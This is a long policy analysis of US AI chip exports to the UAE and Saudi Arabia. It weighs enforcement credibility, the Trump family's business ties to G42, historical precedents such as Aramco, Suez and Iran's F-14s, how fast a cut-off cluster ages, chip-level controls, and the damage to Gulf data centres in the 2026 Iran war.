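In *America and the Gulf Must Work Together on Artificial Intelligence*, Vandenbroeck argues that Washington can withhold replacement chips if the host country breaks the terms, but advises doing so only as a last resort. Such a threat can also be time-inconsistent. It is easy to make but may be hard to carry out, because by the time a president has to act, American companies may have billions of dollars' worth of equipment in the country.

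If OpenAI got 6 per cent of its computing from Abu Dhabi, it would plead for a settlement, and so would Nvidia, which would be losing sales. American AI companies also want Gulf money. Powers (2026) reports in *Nvidia in the Gulf* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has been trying to raise $50 billion or more from the region's sovereign funds. Powers thinks Gulf rulers expect Washington to help keep them in power in return for their spending on AI. If that is right, they would treat strict enforcement as a breach by Washington.

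The rulers have some reason to doubt American threats. In 2019 Congress voted to block arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and Trump vetoed the resolutions. As a candidate, Joe Biden promised to make the Saudis a "pariah" over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, but he visited Jeddah as president in July 2022. That October he promised "consequences" after Saudi Arabia and its partners cut oil production, but he did little to follow through.

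The best counterexample is Turkey, which the United States removed from the F-35 fighter programme in July 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system. Turkey was a NATO ally that had paid for aircraft and made hundreds of parts for them, but American officials feared that the Russian radar would reveal how to detect the F-35. This suggests that Washington would enforce its terms on Chinese access, which it sees as a direct threat to its own forces, much more readily than a term about surveillance in Riyadh.

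American policy also changes for reasons unrelated to the Gulf. G42 agreed to drop Chinese technology in 2024 to get American chips. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse to license exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China itself. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority for advanced chips before exports to China and other "countries of concern". The Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026) names the UAE as one of those countries. If the act became law, a chip shortage in America could cut supplies to Abu Dhabi even if it had kept its side of the agreement.

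Washington can also demand more once the other side has committed itself, as Vernon expected host governments to do. In autumn 2025, after the UAE had committed to the campus, AGSI warned that American officials might attach further investment conditions to the licences.

### The Emirati stake in the Trump family's company

Private interests could also affect enforcement. A spokesperson for World Liberty, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, confirmed to Fortune that Sheikh Tahnoon's side bought the $500 million stake in the company. Weiss (2026), who reports this in *How a 'spy sheikh' bought 49% of the Trump family's flagship crypto*, adds that the two men who signed for the sheikh also held top positions at G42.

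The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase in January 2026. Of the first $250 million, $187 million was for Trump family entities and at least $31 million was for entities linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, according to the summary of the Journal's report in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business* (2026). G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, then joined World Liberty's board, according to Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security For Sale*. Both men were therefore directors of a company that the president's family ran while the administration was deciding how many chips G42 could have.

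Nobody has proven that the money bought anything. World Liberty calls any link to chip policy "100% false", and the White House says Trump's children manage his assets in a trust. Trump said in February that he did not know about the investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Trump Asked if Foreign Investors Are Buying Influence* (2026) reports that when a television interviewer asked him in November whether foreign investors in the company thought they were buying influence, he answered "I don't know". The article adds that nobody has established a link.

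The Senate Democrats list ten policy actions that helped the UAE after the purchase, but the list is weaker evidence than it looks that the purchase influenced policy. Repealing the Diffusion Rule, for example, freed most of the world from the same limits. G42 also waited ten months after the $500 million purchase for its first licence, a long delay if the money was buying favourable treatment. The UAE's role in the war with Iran is enough to explain the July 2026 rule, though it cannot explain the May 2025 framework.

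For compliance, the business ties matter more than whether there was a bargain. Trump's family is in business with G42's chairman, so Trump has a personal reason not to punish G42, and the chairman knows it. Saudi Arabia has ties to the family too, because its sovereign wealth fund put $2 billion into the investment firm of Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, in 2021. These ties make enforcement less likely while Trump is in office.

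They also make a later backlash more likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Gulf governments are preparing "with dread" for inquiries, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Middle East Monarchies Brace for Trump Corruption Probe* (2026). Adevărul's *Monarhiile din Golf se tem de anchetele democraților americani*, a Romanian account of the same report, says Democrats have warned the Gulf states that refusing to cooperate could damage relations with Washington. Diplomats do not expect the governments to hand over their private correspondence.

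Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas in January 2027, and Warren is likely to chair the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls. They could not override a presidential veto on their own, so Congress probably won't block the chip exports before 2029. The courts might intervene first. A shareholder in Circle, which issues a rival stablecoin, sued in October over the Emirati deals, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). The suit relies on the Constitution, which bars officials from taking certain payments from foreign states. Circle did not authorise the suit, and no court has ruled on whether the ban covers the Emirati investment.

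The purchase may therefore have been a poor investment in security for the UAE. Any goodwill it bought came from one family and for one term, and it gave the other party a reason to revisit everything that followed. A ruler making the calculation above would expect lax enforcement until 2029 and a higher risk of a cut-off afterwards, both of which make a breach more attractive.

### How Saudi Arabia took over Aramco

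Saudi Arabia has renegotiated a large American investment before. Standard Oil of California won an oil concession there in 1933 that was meant to last about sixty years. By the late 1940s four American companies owned the business, the Arabian American Oil Company (Aramco). At the end of 1950 the king obtained half of the profits. The companies could set the extra payments against their American taxes, so the US Treasury bore much of the cost.

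The takeover proper began with an agreement that gave the Saudi state 25 per cent from January 1973, rising in steps to 51 per cent in 1982. That schedule lasted about eighteen months, until the government raised its share to 60 per cent in 1974. By 1980 it had 100 per cent. It paid the owners the book value of the assets, which was far less than the oil was worth. The former owners kept working for the government. According to *The Prize*, Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry, they received 21 cents a barrel for their services and could market most of the oil.

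No single step was bad enough to fight over. The companies still made money after each one, and the American government wanted Saudi oil and friendship more than it wanted to defend a contract from 1933. The Saudis also had reason to be patient, because they needed the companies' engineers, tankers and customers, as well as American protection. The compliance rule explains why the Saudis never seized the company outright. It explains the takeover itself less well, because they broke the terms a little at a time and kept most of the cooperation.

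Aramco also obeyed its host government during the oil crisis of October 1973, when Saudi Arabia ordered it to cut production and stop oil from reaching the United States, including the American armed forces. Americans still owned three-quarters of the company. An American data-centre operator in Abu Dhabi today would face stricter export laws than Aramco did, but Aramco's compliance is a reason not to assume that the operator would side with Washington.

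A similar takeover of data centres would happen over years, in board meetings. G42 might ask for a larger share of the chips, then for a stake in the operating company, then for Emirati managers, paying a fair price each time. US officials would find it hard to say which request broke the agreement.

### Egypt and the Suez Canal

Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, nationalised the Suez Canal Company in a single step on 26 July 1956. Its shareholders were mostly British and French, and the British government alone held 44 per cent. The company's concession ran for 99 years from the canal's opening in 1869, so Egypt would have received the canal anyway in November 1968.

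Nasser said in his speech that the canal had taken in $100 million in 1955 and that Egypt had received $3 million of it. Payments of $3 million a year for the remaining twelve years would have been worth about $19 million at a discount factor of 0.9. That is less than a fifth of one year's receipts, although the receipts also had to cover running costs.

Two other events had just made a breach more attractive to Nasser. The last British troops had left their base beside the canal in June, under an agreement of 1954. On 19 July the United States withdrew its offer to help pay for the Aswan High Dam, so he had less American goodwill to lose and a new need for the canal's revenue.

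The company's foreign pilots walked out in September, and many people in London and Paris expected traffic to stop, but Egyptian pilots and new recruits kept the ships moving. Israel, Britain and France then invaded, and American financial pressure forced Britain and France to withdraw. Egypt kept the canal and agreed in 1958 to pay the shareholders 28.3 million Egyptian pounds.

The Suez Canal was a much better thing to seize than a data centre would be, because it needed dredging and pilots but no new parts from Paris every few years, and ships had no good alternative to it. The timing is a closer parallel. Egypt acted after the foreign troops guarding the canal had left, when its most important partner had just cancelled a promised benefit and the canal concession had only a short time left to run. A sudden chip ban combined with an American military withdrawal would put a Gulf ruler in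 much the same position.

### Why the UAE still does not enrich uranium

The enrichment ban in the UAE's nuclear agreement with the United States is the best evidence that a Gulf monarchy can keep a long promise about a strategic technology. The agreement took effect in December 2009 and runs until 2039. Enrichment makes uranium usable as reactor fuel or, at higher levels, in a bomb. The UAE also gave up reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, and wrote both promises into its own law. There is no public sign that it has broken either promise in seventeen years.

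The UAE got a lot in return. Days after the agreement took effect, it ordered four reactors from a South Korean group for about $20 billion. The project needed Washington's approval because the design used American technology. The reactors now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity, and the UAE buys their fuel on the world market for less than it would cost to make at home. A secret enrichment plant would put all of that at risk, and the UAE would have to hide the plant from international inspectors for years.

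The ban has also lasted through several American presidencies and one change of ruler in Abu Dhabi, when Mohamed bin Zayed succeeded his brother Khalifa in 2022. The change of ruler is only weak evidence that future successors would keep the ban, because Mohamed had already been running the country for years.

In 2015, after the nuclear deal with Iran, Congressman Ed Royce said the Emirati ambassador had told him the UAE no longer felt bound by the ban on uranium enrichment, though the country's official position did not change. A side document to the agreement lets the UAE ask for new terms if another country in the region gets a better deal from Washington. The Iranian news agency Mehr, citing the Washington Post, reported that the Trump administration agreed in July 2026 to let Saudi Arabia build reactors with American technology. Saudi leaders have long refused to give up enrichment.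 If the new agreement allows it, the UAE could use the side document to ask for the same right.

| | Uranium enrichment | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| What the host promised | No enrichment or reprocessing at all | No published limit on most of its own uses |
| Time needed for a breach | Years, to build a plant | Possibly a day, to give the chips other work |
| Who checks | International inspectors | US officials and suppliers, partly under secret terms |
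| Alternative to a breach | Buying fuel | Buying access to models, unless the seller objects to the use |
| Other suppliers | The main nuclear exporters follow common guidelines | Chinese companies sell weaker chips |
| Legal form | Thirty-year agreement and Emirati law | American rules that a new administration can rewrite |

The two governments could remove some of the differences in the table by signing a long-term agreement on chips, putting it before Congress and letting outsiders inspect the sites. The difference in the row on other suppliers would be harder to remove, because China is unlikely to join an American embargo. The UAE is also the only member of its new American export group that does not belong to the existing groups of exporting countries, according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips*.

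The hardest difference to remove is how long a breach would take. The nuclear agreement works because the UAE never received the dangerous equipment, so a future ruler who wanted it would have to start building while other countries still had time to react. With chips, the equipment arrives first and the promise is about how the owner uses it. A chip agreement closer to the nuclear ban would limit what may be in the country, such as the number of chips that the ruling family's companies own or the model weights stored there. Inspectors can count chips, and a ruler who wanted more would still have to get them from somebody.

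## Dependence on foreign chips, models and engineers

Defenders of the Gulf projects have a good reply to the fifth premise. They argue that a ruler who broke an export agreement would still need foreign chips, software, models and engineers, and so would his successor. This reply holds only if losing those suppliers would hurt soon enough to matter and no one else could replace them.

### Chips and spare parts

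Almost all of the Gulf's access to advanced chips depends on Nvidia, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Adding a second supplier does little to reduce dependence on the United States, because chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals. Humain is running AMD chips in Saudi Arabia, linked by Cisco equipment, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), but AMD and Cisco are also American companies.

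If the UAE or Saudi Arabia lost access to new chips, its existing machines would keep running, but the effects would build up over years because data centres replace their chips and servers every three to six years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that this depreciation costs about seven times as much per year as electricity. Cheap energy, the Gulf's main contribution, therefore reduces the smaller of the two costs.

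Humain's orders also arrive in batches, so Washington can refuse each new one. June Park, a political economist, told EnterpriseAM that the Saudi licence "may be ephemeral", since American officials can revoke it for a single product or user.

Some chips fail long before their replacement date. Meta reported in 2024 that it trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 54 days, and that faulty chips or chip memory interrupted training about 220 times, equivalent to roughly 9 faults per 100 chips a year. At that rate, if every fault permanently disabled a chip and no spares arrived, a cluster would lose about a quarter of its chips in three years. The real loss would be smaller because technicians can repair some faults and take parts from broken servers.

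### Software, models and staff

Nvidia's software would keep working after a break, but the updates would stop, so security holes would stay open. New models would also increasingly need newer software. A competent team could cope for a year or two, with growing difficulty.

Losing a hosted model would hurt much sooner, because OpenAI could stop the service within hours. A copy of the weights on site would keep working, but without updates. Dependence on foreign models is still the weakest of the ties, since the ruler could switch to an open-weight model only about four months behind. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) argues that cheap, capable Chinese models of this kind are a problem for an American strategy built around chips.

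The Middle East Institute says the Gulf needs American technical talent as well as American chips. The war has made that talent harder to attract. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, some developers in the region have changed their rules on working in person, and one workforce analyst expects salaries to include extra hazard pay.

The United States has withdrawn engineers from a foreign industry before. In October 2022 it barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Within days, American staff had stopped work at several Chinese companies, and the Dutch toolmaker ASML had told its American employees to stop serving customers in China. The withdrawal hurt the Chinese chip industry, but enough local engineers remained to continue the work, and in August 2023 Huawei released a phone containing an advanced chip from SMIC, China's leading chipmaker.

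The UAE and Saudi Arabia have far fewer local engineers than China. But running a data centre is much easier than making chips, and many of the technicians come from South Asia and other Arab countries, so an American order would not apply to them.

| What the rulers need | Main suppliers | When the loss would hurt | What would end the need |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Nvidia and AMD | One to three years | Comparable chips from China or home |
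| Spare parts and software | Nvidia, AMD, Cisco and server makers | Months | A large stock of parts and a skilled local team |
| Model updates | OpenAI and other American developers | Hours for a hosted service, months for a copy on site | Open-weight models, for most government work |
| Engineers | American companies and a mostly foreign workforce | Days to weeks | Trained citizens, or AI that can maintain the machines |

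Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute is more optimistic about the Gulf's position. He told EnterpriseAM that sovereignty is "a spectrum of growing autonomy" and that open-source models, abundant energy and disciplined capital are moving the region along it. Open models do reduce dependence on OpenAI, but energy and capital only help Gulf rulers get chips if someone is willing to sell to them.

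### How fast a cut-off cluster ages

A cluster that gets no new chips loses its share of world compute at a rate set by everybody else's building:

share after n years = starting share ÷ gⁿ

Here g is the factor by which the world total grows each year. Suppose a cluster starts with 4 per cent of the world's compute, which is more than the Gulf will probably have by 2030:

| Yearly growth of the world total | After one year | After two years | After three years |
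|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 3.1% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2.5 times | 1.6% | 0.64% | 0.26% |
| 3 times | 1.3% | 0.44% | 0.15% |

The 2.5 figure comes from a study of more than 500 AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, which Epoch AI summarised in its newsletter. They found that the performance of the leading machines grew by a factor of 2.5 each year from 2019 to 2025. Applying that rate to the world total is an assumption, since the leading machines could grow faster or slower than the rest.

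Direct estimates of growth in the world total are close to that rate or higher. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* estimates growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the total tripled in 2025. The most recent figure, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, is 2.6 times for the year to November 2026. This is the best one to use, and it barely changes the result, giving the cluster a share of 0.23 per cent after three years.

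Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. This figure is easy to confuse with the growth of total computing power, but it measures only additions. The two figures are consistent, because if additions keep growing at a steady 2.5 times a year, the total eventually grows at about the same rate.

A finished Stargate UAE would start with a share below 4 per cent. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If that total triples in 2026 and grows 2.5 times in 2027, the site's two million will be about 1.3 per cent of it at the start of 2028. After three years without new chips, the site's share would be under 0.1 per cent.

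Old chips' share of world capacity falls even faster for running AI agents. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for this work grew 4.6 times in a year, because newer systems have better memory and faster links between chips as well as more arithmetic power. At that rate, a 4 per cent share would fall to 0.04 per cent in three years if no new chips were added.

None of these growth rates is likely to last. If growth slowed from 2.5 times in the first year to 2 times in the second and 1.6 times in the third, the cluster would have a 0.5 per cent share after three years. That is almost twice its share in the steady case, but it would still have lost seven-eighths of its starting share.

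### Why old chips can do more each year

A cluster can become more useful even as its share falls, because better algorithms let the same chips do more each year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the same chips could do the work of about 23 times as many after three years, if their owner could use the new methods. This figure is very uncertain, since the paper's range of five to fourteen months per halving gives multiples from about 6 to nearly 150.

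The rest of the world would have the same methods and more chips, so the cluster's relative position would not improve. Its absolute ability would still rise a great deal. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* predicts that small, cheap models will quickly match today's frontier.

Whether a ruler cut off from new chips should worry about his share therefore depends on what he wants to do. If he is trying to hack a well-defended country or sell AI services against American competitors, his relative position matters, because his opponents will have newer machines. It doesn't matter for domestic surveillance, because his subjects aren't competing with him in computing power. The earlier estimate for reading every UAE resident's messages was about 3,300 chips. If the computing power needed to run models fell as fast as Ho and colleagues' figure, the same job would need fewer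 than 150 chips three years later, so a chip embargo would hardly limit surveillance.

The ruler could get many of the new methods for free from open-weight models and published papers, at least while Chinese and American developers kept releasing them. Some improvements also need new hardware. For example, Nvidia's Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, but the older H100 has no hardware for this, so it gains less from models built for 4-bit calculation.

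Memory could become another limit. Huawei expects models to grow towards 10 trillion parameters and then past 100 trillion by 2030, according to Gulf News' *Beyond chatbots*. At 4 bits each, 10 trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes, which fits in one of Stargate UAE's GB300 cabinets with about 20 terabytes of chip memory. A model with 100 trillion would need at least three cabinets and would probably run more slowly as a result. Huawei sells AI hardware, so it has an interest in forecasting enormous models, but old machines may still be unable to run the best new models at a useful speed.

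### Conditions built into the chips

Washington could shorten the wait by building its conditions into the hardware. Engineers and policy researchers have discussed three main ways to do this.

A location check finds the maximum distance between a chip and a trusted server by timing the chip's reply. The server sends a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Nothing travels faster than light, so if a server in Abu Dhabi gets the reply within 10 milliseconds of sending the message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in China.

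Location-checking technology is the closest to general use. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in. The Chip Security Act would make some form of location checking compulsory. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach the act to the annual defence bill, but it was not yet law.

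The act may require less than its name suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a committee version from March that lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic" inspections, and gives it up to a year to impose them. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections should be random so that nobody can prepare for them. If chips were seized in Abu Dhabi, even a perfect location check would be of little use, because it would correctly report that they were still there.

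A renewable licence would be much more relevant. The chip would work only while it held a valid digital permit, which might last 90 days or cover a fixed amount of computing. The issuer would sign each new permit, and the chip would check the signature. Without a renewal, the chip would stop or slow down. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, described a version of this in 2024. Intel already sells server processors with extra features that customers pay to unlock, so some of the technology exists. No company is publicly known to sell an AI chip that needs an export permit to keep running.

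Such a licence would affect the ruler's decision about whether to commit a breach more than any written term could. If he did, he would lose the use of the chips within 90 days, rather than 94 per cent of his share over three years.

Remote shut-off goes further by letting someone disable the equipment immediately. Nvidia says its AI chips have no remote shut-off, but some other machines do. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of it to Chechnya, where they found that the dealer had locked it remotely. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could disable their most advanced chipmaking machines if China invaded Taiwan.

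Nvidia also says that its chips should not have a kill switch. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a built-in switch would give hackers and hostile states a target and damage trust in American technology. He compared it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the US government. The project failed after the security researcher Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the chip's design in 1994. Chinese officials had summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in its H20 chip days before Reber wrote, so the company also had a commercial reason to object.

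Security researchers have other objections. Anyone who held or stole the signing keys would have power over a large part of the world's computing. Mistakes could be as bad as attacks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Researchers also doubt that a chip's protection could last forever against a state that had the chip in a laboratory, though two years of protection would cover most of the chip's competitive life.

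The industry's claim that checks are technically impossible is weaker. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. His account also concerns tracking, which is much less drastic than a licence or a shut-off.

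The Gulf rulers would also object, because a renewable licence would let any future US president switch off their ministries' computing over an unrelated dispute. They might accept this to get the best chips, but it would make Chinese chips more attractive. The licensing mechanism would also have to be built into the chips before they left the factory, so each shipment without it adds to the stock that Washington cannot control this way.

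### What happened to Iran's F-14s

Iran's 79 American F-14 fighters are a good test of how long advanced equipment stays useful without its maker's support. After the 1979 revolution, Iran lost American technicians and spare parts, and the new government jailed or dismissed many of its own pilots.

Iran's F-14s kept flying anyway. When Iraq invaded in September 1980, Iran released pilots from prison and took parts from some F-14s to repair others. Western estimates of how many could fly were often very low, but about 25 flew over Tehran together in February 1985. They remained dangerous to Iraqi pilots for most of the eight-year war, partly because of their long-range radar.

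The Reagan administration also secretly broke the US embargo in 1985 and 1986 by supplying Iran with anti-tank missiles and parts for its Hawk air-defence missiles, hoping to free American hostages in Lebanon. Iran kept looking for F-14 parts for decades. In 2007, after the US Navy had retired its F-14s, the Pentagon stopped selling their surplus parts because it feared Iran would get them through middlemen.

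Iran therefore got far more use out of the aircraft than a strict view of dependence would predict. In one respect, a cluster should be even easier to keep running, because it contains many thousands of identical chips and one broken server can supply parts for many others, whereas Iran had only 79 aircraft to strip.

Fighters age much more slowly than chips. If world compute grew 2.5-fold each year, a cluster that started with 4 per cent of it and received no new chips would have less than 0.003 per cent after eight years. Iraq's air force did not grow that fast during its eight-year war with Iran. Iran's F-14s did eventually become obsolete, and in June 2025 Israeli aircraft operated over Tehran and destroyed some of them on the ground.

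The case supports the critics' point that equipment cut off from its maker can serve a hostile government for decades, especially against weak opponents. It also supports the defenders' point that the equipment eventually stops being a match for the maker's own forces. With chips, this would take two or three years instead of thirty.

### Chinese chips as a substitute

The simplest way for the UAE and Saudi Arabia to end their dependence on America would be to buy from China. Huawei is trying to sell to the region. It has run a cloud service in Saudi Arabia since 2023, and Gulf News reports that the company planned to show its latest AI systems to Gulf customers in December 2026.

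Huawei cannot yet replace Nvidia, though. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Ascend 950 has about half the performance of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch expects Huawei to produce the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, compared with 23 million from Nvidia. At that rate, a finished Stargate UAE would need more than two years of Huawei's entire output, and Chinese companies want those chips too.

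Huawei's main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Epoch AI also expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. The Middle East Institute thinks the gap is smaller and that Beijing might close it in a few years, but agrees that China cannot yet supply gigawatt-scale sites.

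*China's AI chip deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, is even more pessimistic about Huawei. It claims that Huawei's output would be less than half of Nvidia's even if it rose a hundredfold by 2027. This conflicts with Epoch's estimates, which imply that a hundredfold rise would take Huawei to almost four times Nvidia's 2026 output.

Huawei's own data centre at Horinger has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents, uses 170 MW and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The first phase of Stargate UAE should have about three times the computing power while using only slightly more electricity. Horinger cost about four times as much per unit of computing power as Epoch's estimate for the full Stargate site.

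Software is a further problem with Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as buggy, badly documented and unstable. This is starting to change. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek said it had optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips. A ruler who only wanted to run that model would not have to solve the software problems himself.

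He might not need many chips either. On paper, one of Nvidia's B300 chips does as much arithmetic as nearly seven of Huawei's Ascend 950s. Reading every UAE resident's messages would therefore take about 22,000 Ascends instead of 3,300 B300s, or 1.5 per cent of the number Huawei is expected to make in 2026. Chinese chips are already good enough to end the dependence on American chips for surveillance, but nowhere near good enough to compete at the frontier.

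Chinese AI chip exports have been small so far. Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, reports that Huawei offered Egypt 2,008 Ascend chips, and that the State Department responded by assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Washington evidently thinks even a small sale is worth opposing. Buying from Huawei would also leave a Gulf ruler dependent on Beijing, which sets conditions of its own and is short of chips itself.

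A ruler under an embargo could also smuggle in American chips. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips reaching China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025. If a server with eight chips costs about $300,000, that is around 80,000 chips, fewer than the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE will hold. Smuggling on this scale could supply a surveillance project, but not replace the ageing chips at a gigawatt site.

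Making chips domestically would take longest. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that TSMC and Samsung had discussed building factories in the UAE. Even with its experience and American government support, TSMC took more than four years to go from announcing its first Arizona plant, in May 2020, to volume production there in late 2024. A Gulf factory would also need machines from ASML and American toolmakers, and the US government can help block their sale.

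Less advanced parts of a data centre will be easier to make locally. The National describes Strataphy, a Saudi company whose cooling systems compete with those of American suppliers. David Bach, the president of the Swiss business school IMD, told the newspaper that unpredictable American policy was both a risk and "a tremendous opportunity" for the region. Each threat from Washington gives Gulf rulers another reason to reduce their dependence. But tighter chip controls could also delay the data centres that Strataphy hopes to cool, according to the same article.

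### A slowdown or a short decisive period

The dependence would also weaken if computing improved more slowly. A cluster cut off from new chips loses half its share of total computing power in about nine months if that total grows 2.5 times a year, but in more than two and a half years if it grows 1.3 times a year. If new chips were hardly better than old ones, a ruler could also keep his machines until they broke down, and the refresh every three to six years would no longer give Washington much leverage.

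Epoch AI notes that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year and cannot keep growing at recent rates for long unless AI speeds up the whole economy. It also sees hints that growth in chip sales is already slowing, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between two generations of Nvidia chips. A ruler deciding in 2026 would be unwise to count on a slowdown, but one is a serious possibility by the early 2030s, when the Gulf sites might be complete.

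The defenders' reply is weaker if existing compute is decisive during a short period, because seized chips would have little time to age. A 4 per cent share that shrinks by a factor of 2.5 a year is still 3.2 per cent after three months and 2.5 per cent after six. If Aschenbrenner is right that AI could compress a decade of research into about a year, a ruler who seized a large cluster at the start of that year would keep much of its value during the months that mattered.

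He would still have to recognise the period while it was happening, hold recent model weights and the means to improve them, and make better use of a few per cent of world compute than the Americans made of most of it. This seems unlikely for a Gulf state on its own. But if it did happen, it would be too late for stopping the next shipment of chips to help, and the United States would have to rely on locks already built into the hardware or on force.

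## War damage and dependence on foreign protection

Gulf rulers need chips, engineers and help defending their data centres against missiles and drones. The 2026 war with Iran is the best evidence so far on whether they could use their compute without a foreign protector.

### The strikes and threats of 2026

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February. Iran fired back at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists Amazon's data centres among Iran's first targets. In early March, drones hit two Amazon buildings in the UAE, and in Bahrain a nearby strike damaged a third.

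Fortune (2026) reported failures in banking, payments and delivery apps across the region. Iran's Fars News Agency said that Iran had deliberately attacked the Bahrain data centre to learn how such centres supported its enemies' military and intelligence work. The US military does use Amazon's cloud, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, but it is not known whether the strikes affected that work. The strikes were probably the first deliberate bombing of data centres in a war. The United States then attacked an Iranian data centre, according to Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*.

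On 31 March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that they would treat 18 American companies in the Gulf as "legitimate targets", according to Simanjuntak, a fellow at the Asia Society. Iran threatened Stargate UAE on 3 April, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026). A video from Iran's armed forces included a map of the site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location had not been public, and two people later confirmed it to Reuters. The nearby Al Dhafra Air Base had come under attack.

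The two sides agreed a ceasefire in June, but it broke down after Iran fired on tankers that it accused of violating the terms, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*. At the end of November, the United States was still blockading Iran and occasionally striking Iranian targets.

On 10 October, the Houthis, an Iran-backed Yemeni movement, hit Riyadh's main airport. The attack killed at least 13 people and injured more than 300, The National reported. Saudi Arabia postponed its main investment conference, where Humain's chief executive had been due to speak.

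Two days later Iran's state broadcaster, PressTV, published an interview with Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the country's Supreme National Security Council. In *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets* (2026), he threatened data centres and AI sites across the region. He repeated the threat to CNN in late November, saying, "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet" (quoted in Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026).

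Analysts told CNN that he was exaggerating. According to Știrile ProTV's Romanian report on their comments, *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, only 3 per cent of the world's commercial data centres are in the Middle East, and the damage would fall mainly on Gulf economies. The 3 per cent figure is consistent with the small Gulf share of world AI compute estimated earlier.

### More than six months without Amazon's cloud

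Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", separate groups of data centres, so that customers' services can keep running if one fails. After one Bahrain zone was damaged in March, the company advised customers to move elsewhere. A second zone failed in April and took the whole region offline.

On 15 September, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones. The disruption had already lasted more than six months, and Amazon gave no date for its end. For Bahrain, it promised only another update in early 2027, about nine months after the region went down.

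Most customers had moved out in time, but some who stayed lost data permanently. Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran* notes that Gulf laws requiring sensitive data to stay in the country can make moving harder. A ministry that obeyed these laws and kept no copy abroad was at the greatest risk of losing its data.

Khazna says it fared much better. Its chief commercial officer told Khaleej Times that all its data centres had kept running and that the new campus had suffered no delivery delays, because hundreds of pieces of equipment were already stored on site. Khazna has a commercial interest in appearing reliable, so this needs independent confirmation. If it is true, Iran may have chosen its targets by nationality, or Khazna may have been lucky.

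### From one campus to a network

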